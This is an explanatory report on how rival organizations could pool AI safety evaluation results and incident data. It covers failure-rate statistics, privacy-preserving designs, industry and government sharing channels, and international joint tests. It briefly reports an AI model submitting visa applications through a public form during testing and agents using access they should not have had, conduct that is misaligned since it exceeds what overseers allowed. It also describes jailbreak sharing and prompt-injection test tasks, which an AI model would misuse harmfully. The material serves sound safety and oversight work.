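# Pooling Safety Evaluation Results Among Organizations That Distrust One Another

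## What is a safety data pool, and what is it for?

A safety data pool is an arrangement in which several organizations combine data about the safety of AI systems to produce a result that all or some of them receive. The contributing organizations are the pool's members, and the body that runs it is its operator. The result can be as simple as the number of failures of a given kind divided by the number of runs, counted across all members. A run is one use of the system, such as one prompt and its answer.

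Aviation and anesthesiology have such programs, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, cites them as models. For AI, much of the idea is still a research goal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists shared incident reporting and secure infrastructure for outside testing among the needs common to every area of the field. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes work on anonymization, aggregation and access control, so that organizations can share incident details without exposing proprietary information about their models. Pooling is difficult because the data worth sharing are mostly records of the members' own failures, and many of the members are rivals.

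### The members and their data

AI labs, hospitals and national AI institutes hold most of the relevant data. Labs test their models before release and monitor them in use afterwards. Six large developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that works on safety. Hospitals test or use AI tools for diagnosis, documentation and scheduling, and see how those tools behave around real patients, which the vendor often cannot. National AI institutes test models built by others. Nine countries and the European Union have linked their institutes through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES).

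What these organizations might pool falls into a few kinds, and the holder of each has something different to fear.

An *evaluation result* is the measured outcome of a planned test, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model answers. A lab that shares a bad score shows its competitors where its model is weak, and a journalist or customer can turn a set of scores into a ranking. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear "regulatory penalty, competitive disadvantage, or legal liability". Some results also contain dangerous information. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* covers tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and separates what labs should tell the public, what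 they should tell only trusted experts, and what they should keep private.

*Test questions* become less useful when they leak, because a model that has trained on them scores higher than it would on unseen ones. Testers call this contamination. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found strong evidence of it in roughly half of 31 models. Questions can leak by accident. A tester who sends them through a lab's ordinary interface delivers them in plain text to the lab's computers, and they may later end up in training data. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce the risk. Institutes also worry about leaks because a good set of questions about chemical or biological weapons helps anyone who wants to build one.

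*Incident* reports describe events in which a system caused harm or broke a safety rule. Organizations hesitate to share them for fear of lawsuits, regulators and bad press, and hospitals also worry about patient privacy. Companies say little about such events even when they are already public. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) matched 307 incidents from a public database to 21 companies listed in the United States, then searched each company's securities filings for the following twelve months. The filings reported four incidents directly and three more only through a legal consequence. For the remaining 300, or 97.7%, the search found generic language about AI risk or nothing at all. These omissions are not necessarily illegal, because securities law requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, not every mishap. But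 they mean that an outsider cannot reconstruct the incident record from what firms choose to publish. The sample also leaves out every failure that never reached the news.

A *near miss* is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Safety researchers value reports of near misses. According to *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, a study of hospital reporting, the practice of collecting them is founded on the premises that numerous near misses usually precede a major harm and that both have the same causes. A near miss leaves no victim to sue, but a report of one can still embarrass the organization that holds it if a similar event later hurts someone and the report shows that the organization knew of the danger.

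*Attack samples* are inputs that get past a model's safeguards, such as jailbreak prompts. Anyone who receives one has a working attack, and each recipient is another place it could leak from. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK AI Security Institute, the Canadian institute argues for maximum transparency in evaluation but would still withhold weapons-related datasets and insights into jailbreaks.

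### What pooling adds

The strongest statistical reason to pool is that dangerous failures can be rare, and one organization's tests may be too few to catch them. Suppose that a system fails in some serious way once in 100,000 runs, and that a member has run it 50,000 times. If the runs are independent, the chance that the member sees no failure at all is

(1 − 1/100,000)^50,000 ≈ e^(−0.5) ≈ 61%.

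Six members with 50,000 runs each have 300,000 between them, and the chance that all six see nothing is e^(−3), or about 5%.

A longer clean record also supports a stronger conclusion. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons who reported zero complications that after zero events in *n* cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, at 95% confidence, when *n* exceeds 30. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is derived by finding the failure rate *p* that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. One member with 50,000 clean runs can therefore rule out only rates above 6 in 100,000, while six such members can rule out rates above 1 in 100,000 by pooling their results.

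The six need a pool even though at least one of them will probably see a failure without it. On average, between three and four of the six see no failures and have no reason to worry. A member that sees a single failure in 50,000 runs would estimate the rate at 2 in 100,000, twice the true figure, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 to 11 in 100,000. It could easily dismiss the failure as a fluke. If the pool finds the expected three failures in 300,000 runs, its estimate matches the true rate, with an interval from about 0.2 to 3 in 100,000, which is still wide but narrow enough to act on.

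Failure rates near this scale occur in practice. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a direct count of 8 failures in 100,000 runs of one fine-tuned language model. At that rate, a single member with 50,000 runs would miss the problem only about 2% of the time, so a pool would mainly sharpen the estimate. At one failure in a million runs, even the six together would miss it about 74% of the time. Pooling among a handful of members helps most when the failure rate is between these two.

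Rare failures matter because users often send a model orders of magnitude more queries than its testers did, as *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out. A system that fails once in 100,000 queries and answers ten million a day fails about a hundred times daily.

These calculations need both the number of failures and the number of runs, but public records rarely include the number of runs. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a public collection of failures by AI agents, cannot be used to calculate attack-success rates or rank vendors, because public disclosures do not show how much each system was used. *From model failure to system harm*, which proposes a standard form for medical AI incidents, notes the same problem in hospitals, where event counts lack reliable exposure figures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that developers and users of AI systems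 have detailed logs, but only of their own systems. A pool could combine that detail with broader coverage, provided that members with no failures to report also send in their run counts. Leaving out a member's 50,000 clean runs, for example, would make the pooled failure rate too high.

The calculation also assumes that all six members ran the same system, or systems with the same failure rate, and counted failures in the same way. Six hospitals using one vendor's product might come close to meeting these conditions, but six labs with six different models would not.

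### Three separate problems

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes several parts of "privacy", which discussions of data sharing often treat as one thing. Three of these distinctions matter for a pool.

*Secrecy of inputs* means that nobody can read a member's data while the pool computes its result. The 2020 paper compares this secrecy to an envelope, which lets a postal service carry a letter without reading it.

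*Disclosure through the result* is what a recipient can work out from the answer, however well the pool hid the inputs. Suppose a pool of six members reports a total of three failures. A member that had none knows that the other five had three, and in a pool of two it could work out its partner's exact figure by subtraction. A series of results can reveal more. If the total is 3 in March and 40 in April, after a seventh member has joined, everyone can guess that the new failures came from that member. The United Nations (2023) guide to privacy-enhancing technologies for official statistics describes a case in which two countries compare trade records and release information on a product only if at least three companies trade in it.

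*Truthfulness of inputs* concerns whether the data were correct in the first place. The nearest term in the 2020 paper is input verification, which the paper illustrates with the signature on a letter. A signature proves who wrote the letter but not that its contents are true, and a pool needs proof of both.

Progress on one of these can set back another. Keeping inputs secret makes lying easier, because nobody can see and challenge the entry of a member that had three failures and entered zero. In *Distributed HDMM* (2025), a system for computing statistics over data that stay with their holders, participants who enter false values cannot uncover the honest participants' data, but they do make the result wrong. Protocols of this type typically guarantee confidentiality but not correctness.

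Checks on truthfulness can in turn break secrecy. *Armadillo* (2025) describes an earlier protocol in which a central server, while identifying misbehaving participants, receives enough information to unmask their inputs. A dishonest server could falsely accuse an honest participant of cheating and then read that participant's input. Having the server attach proof to each accusation prevents this but requires more communication.

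Protecting the published result makes it less accurate, especially for rare events. The standard tool is differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise so that the result barely depends on any one contribution. At a common setting (a privacy parameter of 1, with the usual Laplace noise), the noise that hides whether a member reported zero failures or five has a standard deviation of about seven, more than twice the true total of three in the example above.

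*Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls anonymizing and aggregating incident data an "eminently solvable engineering problem". That may be fair for removing names and adding up counts, but neither step stops a member from leaving out its worst incidents. Trask and colleagues were also optimistic in 2020, but they argued more specifically that cryptographic proofs can confirm one attribute of a hidden input, much as a driver's license might prove its owner's age and reveal nothing else. How much this helps a pool depends on whether a proof can cover what its members doubt.

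### Five basic designs

A pool's designers have to decide who sees what. The table shows the main options in their simplest form, but real systems often mix them.

| Design | How it works | Who can read a member's data | Who could notice a false entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open exchange | Members send their data directly to one another. | Every member | Every member |
| Trusted operator | Members send their data to one body, which computes the result and passes it on. | The operator | The operator |
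| Secure aggregation | Cryptographic methods compute a total over members' figures without revealing any single figure. | Only the member itself | Nobody, unless the protocol adds checks |
| Federated evaluation | A model goes to each data holder for testing, and only results leave the site. | Only the data holder | Only the data holder, unless the pool adds audits |
| Secure enclave | Members load data or models into a hardware-protected area of a computer, whose owner cannot see the contents, and an agreed program runs there. | Only the member itself, if the hardware and software hold | Nobody directly, though the program can run agreed checks |

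Each of the five gives somebody an answer, but none limits what that answer reveals, so the members must limit that separately.

Open exchange needs the least technology and the most trust. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites this example in a survey of ways labs could work together, and notes that fear of antitrust action may hold them back.

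A trusted operator suits members who distrust one another but can agree on a third party. Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, 2025 guidance from the main American hospital accreditor and a health-AI coalition, recommends such an operator for hospitals. Hospitals would voluntarily report AI-related events and near misses to an independent organization, which would share the lessons without naming the hospital or the patient. But the operator sees everything, so somebody must oversee it. Some members cannot use a trusted operator at all. The United Nations guide drops the option early on because the law forbids most national statistical offices to give sensitive data to any third party.

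The other designs try to do without such a body, but each requires trust in something else. Secure aggregation relies on mathematics, but it can require a lot of computation with large datasets. Federated evaluation, which the medical testing platform MedPerf uses, keeps patient records in the hospital, but its basic form gives the hospital a copy of the model, which labs resist. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) lists user privacy, system security and intellectual property as the reasons AI companies have been reluctant to give outsiders access.

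An enclave can protect both sides by allowing a double-blind evaluation, in which the model's owner never sees the questions and the tester never sees the model's weights, the numbers produced by training. But members must trust the chip maker and the cloud company not to collude. In the 2026 trial by Trask and colleagues, Google owned the model, the cloud and the service that verified the enclave's software, so the testers had to trust Google more than the design ideally requires.

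The kind of data narrows the choice further. Counts of failures and runs fit secure aggregation well because only the total is needed. Attack samples are different because a lab cannot repair its safeguards against a prompt it has never read. Through an enclave, a lab could learn that a rival's jailbreak works on its own model without seeing the text. That warning is useful, but to fix the flaw the lab would still have to find the attack itself or persuade the rival to show it.

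## What do AI labs and governments share today?

AI labs send one another attack samples, warnings about attackers and some findings about dangerous capabilities, and they report incidents to governments. The organizations running the channels in the table below have not announced any way to add up members' evaluation results or any use of secure aggregation. The channels already operating depend on contracts, confidentiality and trust in the recipients.

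| Channel | Latest known status | What it carries | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | In use since March 2025 | Jailbreaks, threats, dangerous capabilities | Six AI labs |
| AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) | Draft memo in February 2026, no launch date | Threats to AI security | AI companies, government, operators of infrastructure |
| US coordination group on AI and cybersecurity | Announced in July 2026 | Software flaws that AI systems find | AI developers and essential services |
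| Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) | Draft proposal in August 2026 | Security incidents and near misses | Affected organizations, with general lessons for everyone |
| US incident-reporting mandate | Announced in October 2026 | Incidents involving AI models | The US government |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned, with a launch hoped for by early 2027 | Rules for testing, reporting and auditing | Developers of the most advanced models |

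### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 and gave it a mandate to set up secure ways of sharing safety information. The Forum spent about a year working out with the member firms' experts and lawyers what rivals could tell one another, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. In the meantime it used a simpler method, alerting researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models.

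All the member firms signed the agreement in March 2025. It is voluntary, and the Forum has so far piloted it only among its six members. It covers three categories of information:

- *Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws.* Examples are jailbreaks, other inputs designed to defeat safeguards, and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from.
- *Threats.* These are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or to manipulate it. Members may share who is behind an attempt, how it works and what technical traces it leaves.
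- *Capabilities of concern.* These are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to build chemical or biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Evaluation results would fit best under capabilities of concern, because a lab usually learns of such a capability by testing for it. The Forum's examples mention information about capabilities, but not scores or failure rates.

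The agreement also restricts what a recipient may do with the information. Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses in its May 2026 brief:

- threat detection, including building profiles of attackers;
- safe development of models, for example by generating training data that closes a known safety gap;
- incident response, by preparing procedures and countermeasures in advance;
- model evaluations, both automated tests and red-teaming (deliberate attacks by testers);
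- safeguards against known methods of attack;
- safety research;
- safety guidance, such as internal policies and compliance procedures;
- monitoring for odd behavior, unauthorized access and misuse;
- vulnerability assessments of the recipient's own systems.

If one lab sends the others a jailbreak, a recipient may add it to its own tests or train its model to refuse it. Mentioning the rival's weakness in a sales pitch falls outside all nine permitted uses. Other cases are less clear, because training that closes a safety gap may also make a model more attractive to customers. A lab also has no obvious way to see what its rivals do with a sample it shares.

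This arrangement is close to open exchange, one of the five basic designs, with a contract added. The Forum says it has built legal and technical infrastructure to keep the exchange confidential and protect intellectual property, but it has not described the technical part. Whatever that part does, recipients need to read a jailbreak to use it as the agreement permits, so the contract has to protect the sender after delivery.

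### What is known about the results

*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 progress update from the Frontier Model Forum, covers the first year of the agreement. The Forum reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It had also used the agreement to develop guidance on how models should answer dual-use prompts, which are requests about biology or cybersecurity that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and datasets for testing models on them. The Forum wanted next to try sharing with AI companies outside its membership and to build channels to governments where needed.

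The May brief says the first year's results are promising and that the sharing led to concrete improvements in safety and security at member firms, but it gives no example that an outsider could check. The Forum has not published the text of the agreement. Neither the update nor the brief says how many items were shared, how much each member contributed or what the penalty is for breaking the rules. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the six firms exchange findings every day or one or two of them supply nearly everything.

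In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors who copy their models by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Distillation is common and often legitimate, but the labs' terms of service forbid customers from using it to build rival products. According to The Star's reprint of the story, *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

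Sharing evidence makes sense here because the copying is spread across many accounts. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) cited Anthropic's report that three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions. That averages about 670 interactions per account, which a busy legitimate customer could also reach. If the same people are using accounts at OpenAI and Google, the three companies might find a pattern in their combined traces that none of them would notice alone.

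Labs' willingness to report copying is weaker evidence that they will share safety failures. A lab that reports a near miss is disclosing its own mistake, whereas a report of copying describes someone else's misconduct, which the other labs have the same commercial reason to stop. It is also unclear from the press accounts whether labs share evidence of copying under the March 2025 agreement, which the Forum scoped to national security and public safety, or under a separate arrangement.

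### Sharing is not the same as reporting

Much of the May brief distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. In *information sharing*, participants continuously tell each other what they have learned, before anything goes wrong. *Incident reporting* starts when an event meets a set definition. Information then goes only from the company to an authority, usually because the law requires it. *Incident response* means containing the damage and recovering from it. The affected developer does most of this itself, sometimes with help from outside lawyers, forensic specialists or government agencies.

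Of the three, information sharing is the closest to a pool. Incident reports could also feed a pool, but only if the authority combined them and gave the companies something back. The Frontier Model Forum has kept to information sharing, and said at a May 2026 workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, that it has no part in mandatory incident reporting.

The brief argues for keeping voluntary sharing among labs separate from mandatory reporting to government. If telling other labs about an event can trigger a duty to tell the government, companies will tell the other labs less. For the same reason, the Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary channels and require reports only for events above a clear threshold. Its members would have to make those reports, so they have an interest in a narrow definition of which events qualify. The argument does not depend on that interest, because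 a vague duty would also produce data that nobody can compare, as each company would interpret it differently.

Five months later, the US government created a mandate that fits the Forum's worry fairly well. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, first reported the story on October 9. The day before, Anthropic had told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form during testing. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports the government's position that AI companies must now disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models as a matter of national security. The statement behind the mandate named no penalty or means of enforcement.

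The definition of an incident is also unclear. Aydogan's account refers to security incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the White House task force as telling labs to report "rogue behaviour", which could cover much more. The wording matters because a definition based on actual harm or on a break-in might have missed the visa applications that prompted the rule. The State Department processed none of them, and the model compromised none of the department's systems.

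Other governments have not settled the question either. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists mandatory incident reporting among the gaps to fill.

### The American government's two sharing bodies

An information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, lets operators in one critical industry, such as water or finance, warn each other about threats. President Trump's AI Action Plan, published in summer 2025, called for an ISAC devoted to AI. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first built around a technology instead of an industry. AI companies would probably use it to exchange threat information and brief the government, which could then warn businesses and infrastructure operators.

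By February 2026 the plan was a draft memo. Nick Andersen, an official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, told reporters that the memo was moving through the government and that there was no timeline for launching the center. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that the government did not want to duplicate what private companies already had. Andersen also worried that a poorly designed center would lead the industry to set up a parallel one.

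A clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities came before the AI-ISAC, in an executive order that Trump signed in June 2026. The think tank IAPS describes it as a Treasury-led hub that coordinates the search for flaws, confirms them and distributes fixes. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* likens it to the AI-ISAC and describes the two as parts of one longer-term plan.

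The coordination group that the White House announced in July appears to result from that order. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that the group brings AI developers together with providers of essential services, such as banks, hospitals and energy networks. The government did not name the developers but said they include makers of open-source models.

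The group deals with flaws in ordinary software that AI systems have become good at finding. A model that finds a hole in a hospital's database has done what its user asked, and a report of the hole contains no information about how often the model itself fails. The group's work may protect hospitals from attack, but hospitals can't use it to learn how often their diagnostic AI makes dangerous mistakes.

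### SAFE

In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organizations around the chip maker Nvidia, published plans for an industry channel called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). It is unrelated to the hospital reporting study mentioned earlier, which has the same abbreviation. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, said the alliance proposed the exchange because organizations mostly investigate AI security incidents internally, and the lessons stay there.

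Of the current proposals, SAFE comes closest to a safety data pool for incidents. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes its draft principles. Members would report incidents and near misses in confidence, and SAFE would promptly notify any other organization affected. Joint reviews would then examine everything involved in the failure, including the model, its safeguards and the people operating it. The results could include tests, detection rules and configurations for anyone to reuse, and no single vendor would control the findings.

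Near misses may be the most valuable information to share. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that an AI agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news, although other organizations running similar agents would want to know about it. He also pointed out that the usual system for software flaws, which gives each flaw an identifying number and a patch, fits agents badly. When an agent uses access it should never have had, there may be nothing to patch, and the agent may behave differently on the next run.

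SAFE was still a draft in August, and its backers were asking the wider community for proposals. The draft principles promise confidentiality, but someone has to read the reports to review them, so the design relies on a trusted operator. The principles also include nothing about collecting the number of runs. Like the public incident records, SAFE could therefore be used to identify a recurring type of failure but not to measure how often it occurs.

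### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been working on another institution, an AI standards body. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees American brokers, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). OpenAI confirmed in mid-September 2026 that the three companies were cooperating on safety. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) quotes OpenAI's policy chief as saying that they needed no antitrust waiver for this, although two senators have proposed one.

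Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. It is provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies had originally wanted a federal role, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

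The rules of the AI safety organization that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of independent auditors, according to Stan. 李 gives the most detailed account, in Chinese, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The working group had not decided whether the organization should run tests itself. Some members thought the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests models, lacked the resources to do everything, but nobody had settled how the two would divide the work. The membership rules were also undecided, and the planners expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of assessments.

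If the body is built as described, it could make pooling easier, though it would not pool results itself. Results from labs that test in different ways cannot sensibly be added together, and common testing rules would remove part of that difficulty. Common rules for incidents could do the same for incident counts. But a reporting standard does not determine who receives the reports, and the published accounts do not mention combining them. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was skeptical of the whole effort, telling The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another organization.

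### What could rival states share?

Most of these channels are American, and at least one helps American labs catch Chinese firms. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) is about what rival countries could share. Its starting point is that the risks of joint safety research vary greatly by subject. These risks include advancing dangerous capabilities, exposing sensitive information and giving a partner an opportunity to do harm.

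"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" concludes that research on verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. Verification mechanisms are ways to check a claim about an AI system without trusting the side that made it. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as how to run a test. These subjects might work better than others because both countries can inspect a verification method before relying on it, and knowing how it works does little to make a model more powerful. Rivals can also share a protocol for measuring something without having to reveal their results.

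The same criteria weigh against sharing much of what a pool would hold. A rival state that received a working jailbreak could use it against the sender's own models. A model's score on a test of biological weapons knowledge shows how far a country's labs have come. Reports of ordinary malfunctions, such as a medical system that misreads a scan, are probably safer to share if they leave out how the system was built.

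If only two governments pooled their figures, secure aggregation would not hide either figure, because each government could subtract its own from the total to get the other's. They would need several more members, or a result much less precise than a total. A more realistic first step is for both countries to adopt the same incident form and test procedure. Each would keep its own records and share no data, but the two could compare records later if relations improved.

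### Does anyone pool the numbers?

A few arrangements produce figures from more than one source. National institutes have run joint tests, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, but the participants in both cases could see the results. The double-blind trial by Trask and colleagues examined only one company's model.

The American government may soon hold something closer to a combined set of results. The June executive order also tells agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks and to decide which models are powerful enough to need special treatment. The director of the National Security Agency makes that decision after consulting other officials, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). One body could then compare several labs' models on the same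 scale. But the labs would not necessarily see each other's results, and the public would learn even less.

Outside auditors will soon see more of AI companies' records as well. In September six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI arm is xAI) signed a White House accord on audits and internal controls. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism to enforce it. In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no binding deadline to finish. Each auditor will examine one company's records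 at a time, which could eventually help a pool by confirming a member's figures but does not combine them with other members' figures.

The Frontier Model Forum describes an exchange of samples, findings and guidance. Its members might also compare failure rates in private, and its technical infrastructure, which it hasn't described, might include some cryptography, but it has published no evidence of either.

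The Forum's test datasets for dual-use prompts are probably the most promising material for a numerical pool. If all six members ran the same dataset, each would have the two counts that a pooled failure rate needs. The Forum has announced no plan to collect those counts. Even if it collected them, the members would still face the problem of adding up results from different models.

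## Can results measured by different organizations be added together?

Members can add up their results only if they measured the same thing in the same way, and cryptography cannot check that they did. If one member submits a rate per attempt and another submits a rate per hundred attempts, a protocol that hides every entry will add the two numbers, and nobody will notice the mistake.

Suppose that two labs each report a 5% attack success rate. The first lab means that 5% of single attempts succeeded. The second lab tried each harmful request 100 times and counted a success if any attempt worked. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds against the first lab's model is

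1 − (1 − 0.05)^100 ≈ 99.4%.

The second lab's rate per attempt is 1 − 0.95^(1/100), or about 0.05%. The first model is about a hundred times as likely to break on any one attempt, yet the average of the two reports is 5%.

The attempts may not be independent, though. If 5% of the first lab's requests work every time and the rest never do, the rate after 100 attempts at each request is still 5%, and the two models may be equally strong. If half of the requests work one time in ten and the rest never do, the rate per attempt is also 5%, but about 50% of the requests will work at least once in 100 attempts. Converting one lab's figure into the other's therefore requires the counts for each request.

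Real systems fall between these cases. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks) that tried each of 79 cybersecurity tasks ten times. One agent had mixed results on 49% of the tasks and the other on 57%; on the rest, each agent always succeeded or always failed.

### What members must agree on first

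Before anyone runs a test, the members of a pool need to settle at least six things.

- *Questions.* Everyone needs the same questions in the same version and language. Even a fixed list can go out of date. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian government, gives the example of a question about who is prime minister of Canada.
- *Number of attempts.* Members must also agree whether one success is enough, and how random the model's output should be.
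- *Tools and limits.* An agent with a broken test environment looks less capable than it is. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, two agents ran into faults in their virtual machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. In a test of hacking ability, a member with faulty machines would report a model that looks safer than it is.
- *Scoring rule.* This covers who or what judges an answer, by which criteria, and how to count refusals and crashed runs.
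- *Definition of an incident.* Members have to decide whether near misses count, and whether ten failures with one cause are one incident or ten.
- *Denominator.* Members can divide failures by runs, users or hours, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose two hospitals record ten incidents each, the first with 100,000 runs and 500 users, the second with 200,000 runs and 200 users. Per run, the first hospital's rate is twice as high. Per user, the second's is two and a half times as high.

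*Best Practice* (2026), from NAAIMES, the network of national AI institutes, tells testers always to keep the scoring criteria and graders the same, but allows prompts and settings to vary with the purpose of the test. Fixing the prompt is not always right, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. A tester who wants to know the most a model can do should look for the prompt that works best on it. But if each member of a pool searches for its own best prompt, the results partly measure how hard each member searched.

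The guidance also leaves out many of the safety results that organizations would want to pool. It mainly covers automated tests of capability, and excludes tests of safeguards, of agents and of a model's propensity to behave in certain ways. As of July 2026, the network planned to work next on further common practices, especially for agents, according to UK AISI.

### The institutes' joint tests

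The network has run three joint testing exercises, mainly to study the methods rather than to rank models. The first took place in November 2024.

In the second, in February 2025, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK examined how two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, handled harmful requests in ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, explain that Singapore ran the tests, a third model judged the answers, and the institutes' human annotators then judged them too. The judge model and the annotators disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, and Telugu, at 15.0%. The most common cause was answers that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information. The judge model often accepted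 these because of the warning.

The same nine participants tested agents in the third exercise. The European Commission reported that the network published the results to accompany its July 2025 meeting in Vancouver. Half of the exercise dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Some tasks were openly malicious. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file or web page containing a malicious instruction, or was vague enough that a careless agent might send private data to the wrong person. The tools were simulated, so the agents could do no real damage.

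Two other models then judged the full record of each run, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, as did human annotators. Seah and colleagues found that the first judge's pass or fail verdict differed from the human one on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, with an average of about 23%. The second judge's verdict differed on 23% to 41%, with an average of about 28%.

That disagreement is large compared with the differences the test was supposed to measure. By the human verdicts, one agent passed about 46% of tasks and the other about 23%. Both judges were stricter than the humans in Mandarin, but in most languages they were too lenient, so their errors would not simply cancel out. A member that relied on a model judge would therefore tend to report that a system was safer than a member that paid people to read the same records would.

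Human verdicts are also an imperfect standard. For example, the annotators disagreed about whether it is acceptable to send personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it. Some also marked doubtful cases "not applicable" more readily than others did. The pass rate was passes divided by all tasks, so marking a doubtful pass "not applicable" lowered it.

In the other half of the exercise, teams from the UK, the EU and Australia gave two agents the same cybersecurity tasks and changed one test setting at a time. Removing a single tool or rewording the instructions had no significant effect on success. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, hurt one agent's performance but not the other's. Seah and colleagues identify the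 affected agent as Model E, while UK AISI, in its shorter account, names Model F. The full paper is more likely to be right, since its statistical analysis and its success rates at each temperature both point to Model E, so anyone who set up a pool from the shorter account would probably have adjusted the wrong model.

### Why more data does not fix a bad judge

Pooling reduces random error, but it leaves a judge's systematic errors untouched. If *p* is the true failure rate, *m* the share of failures that the judge misses and *f* the share of safe runs that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

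*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

If a system fails once in 1,000 runs, and a judge catches every failure but wrongly flags 1% of safe runs, the measured failure rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. Adding results from more members doesn't change this. People can remove the false alarms by checking every flagged run. To find failures that a judge misses, they must also read a sample of the runs it passed.

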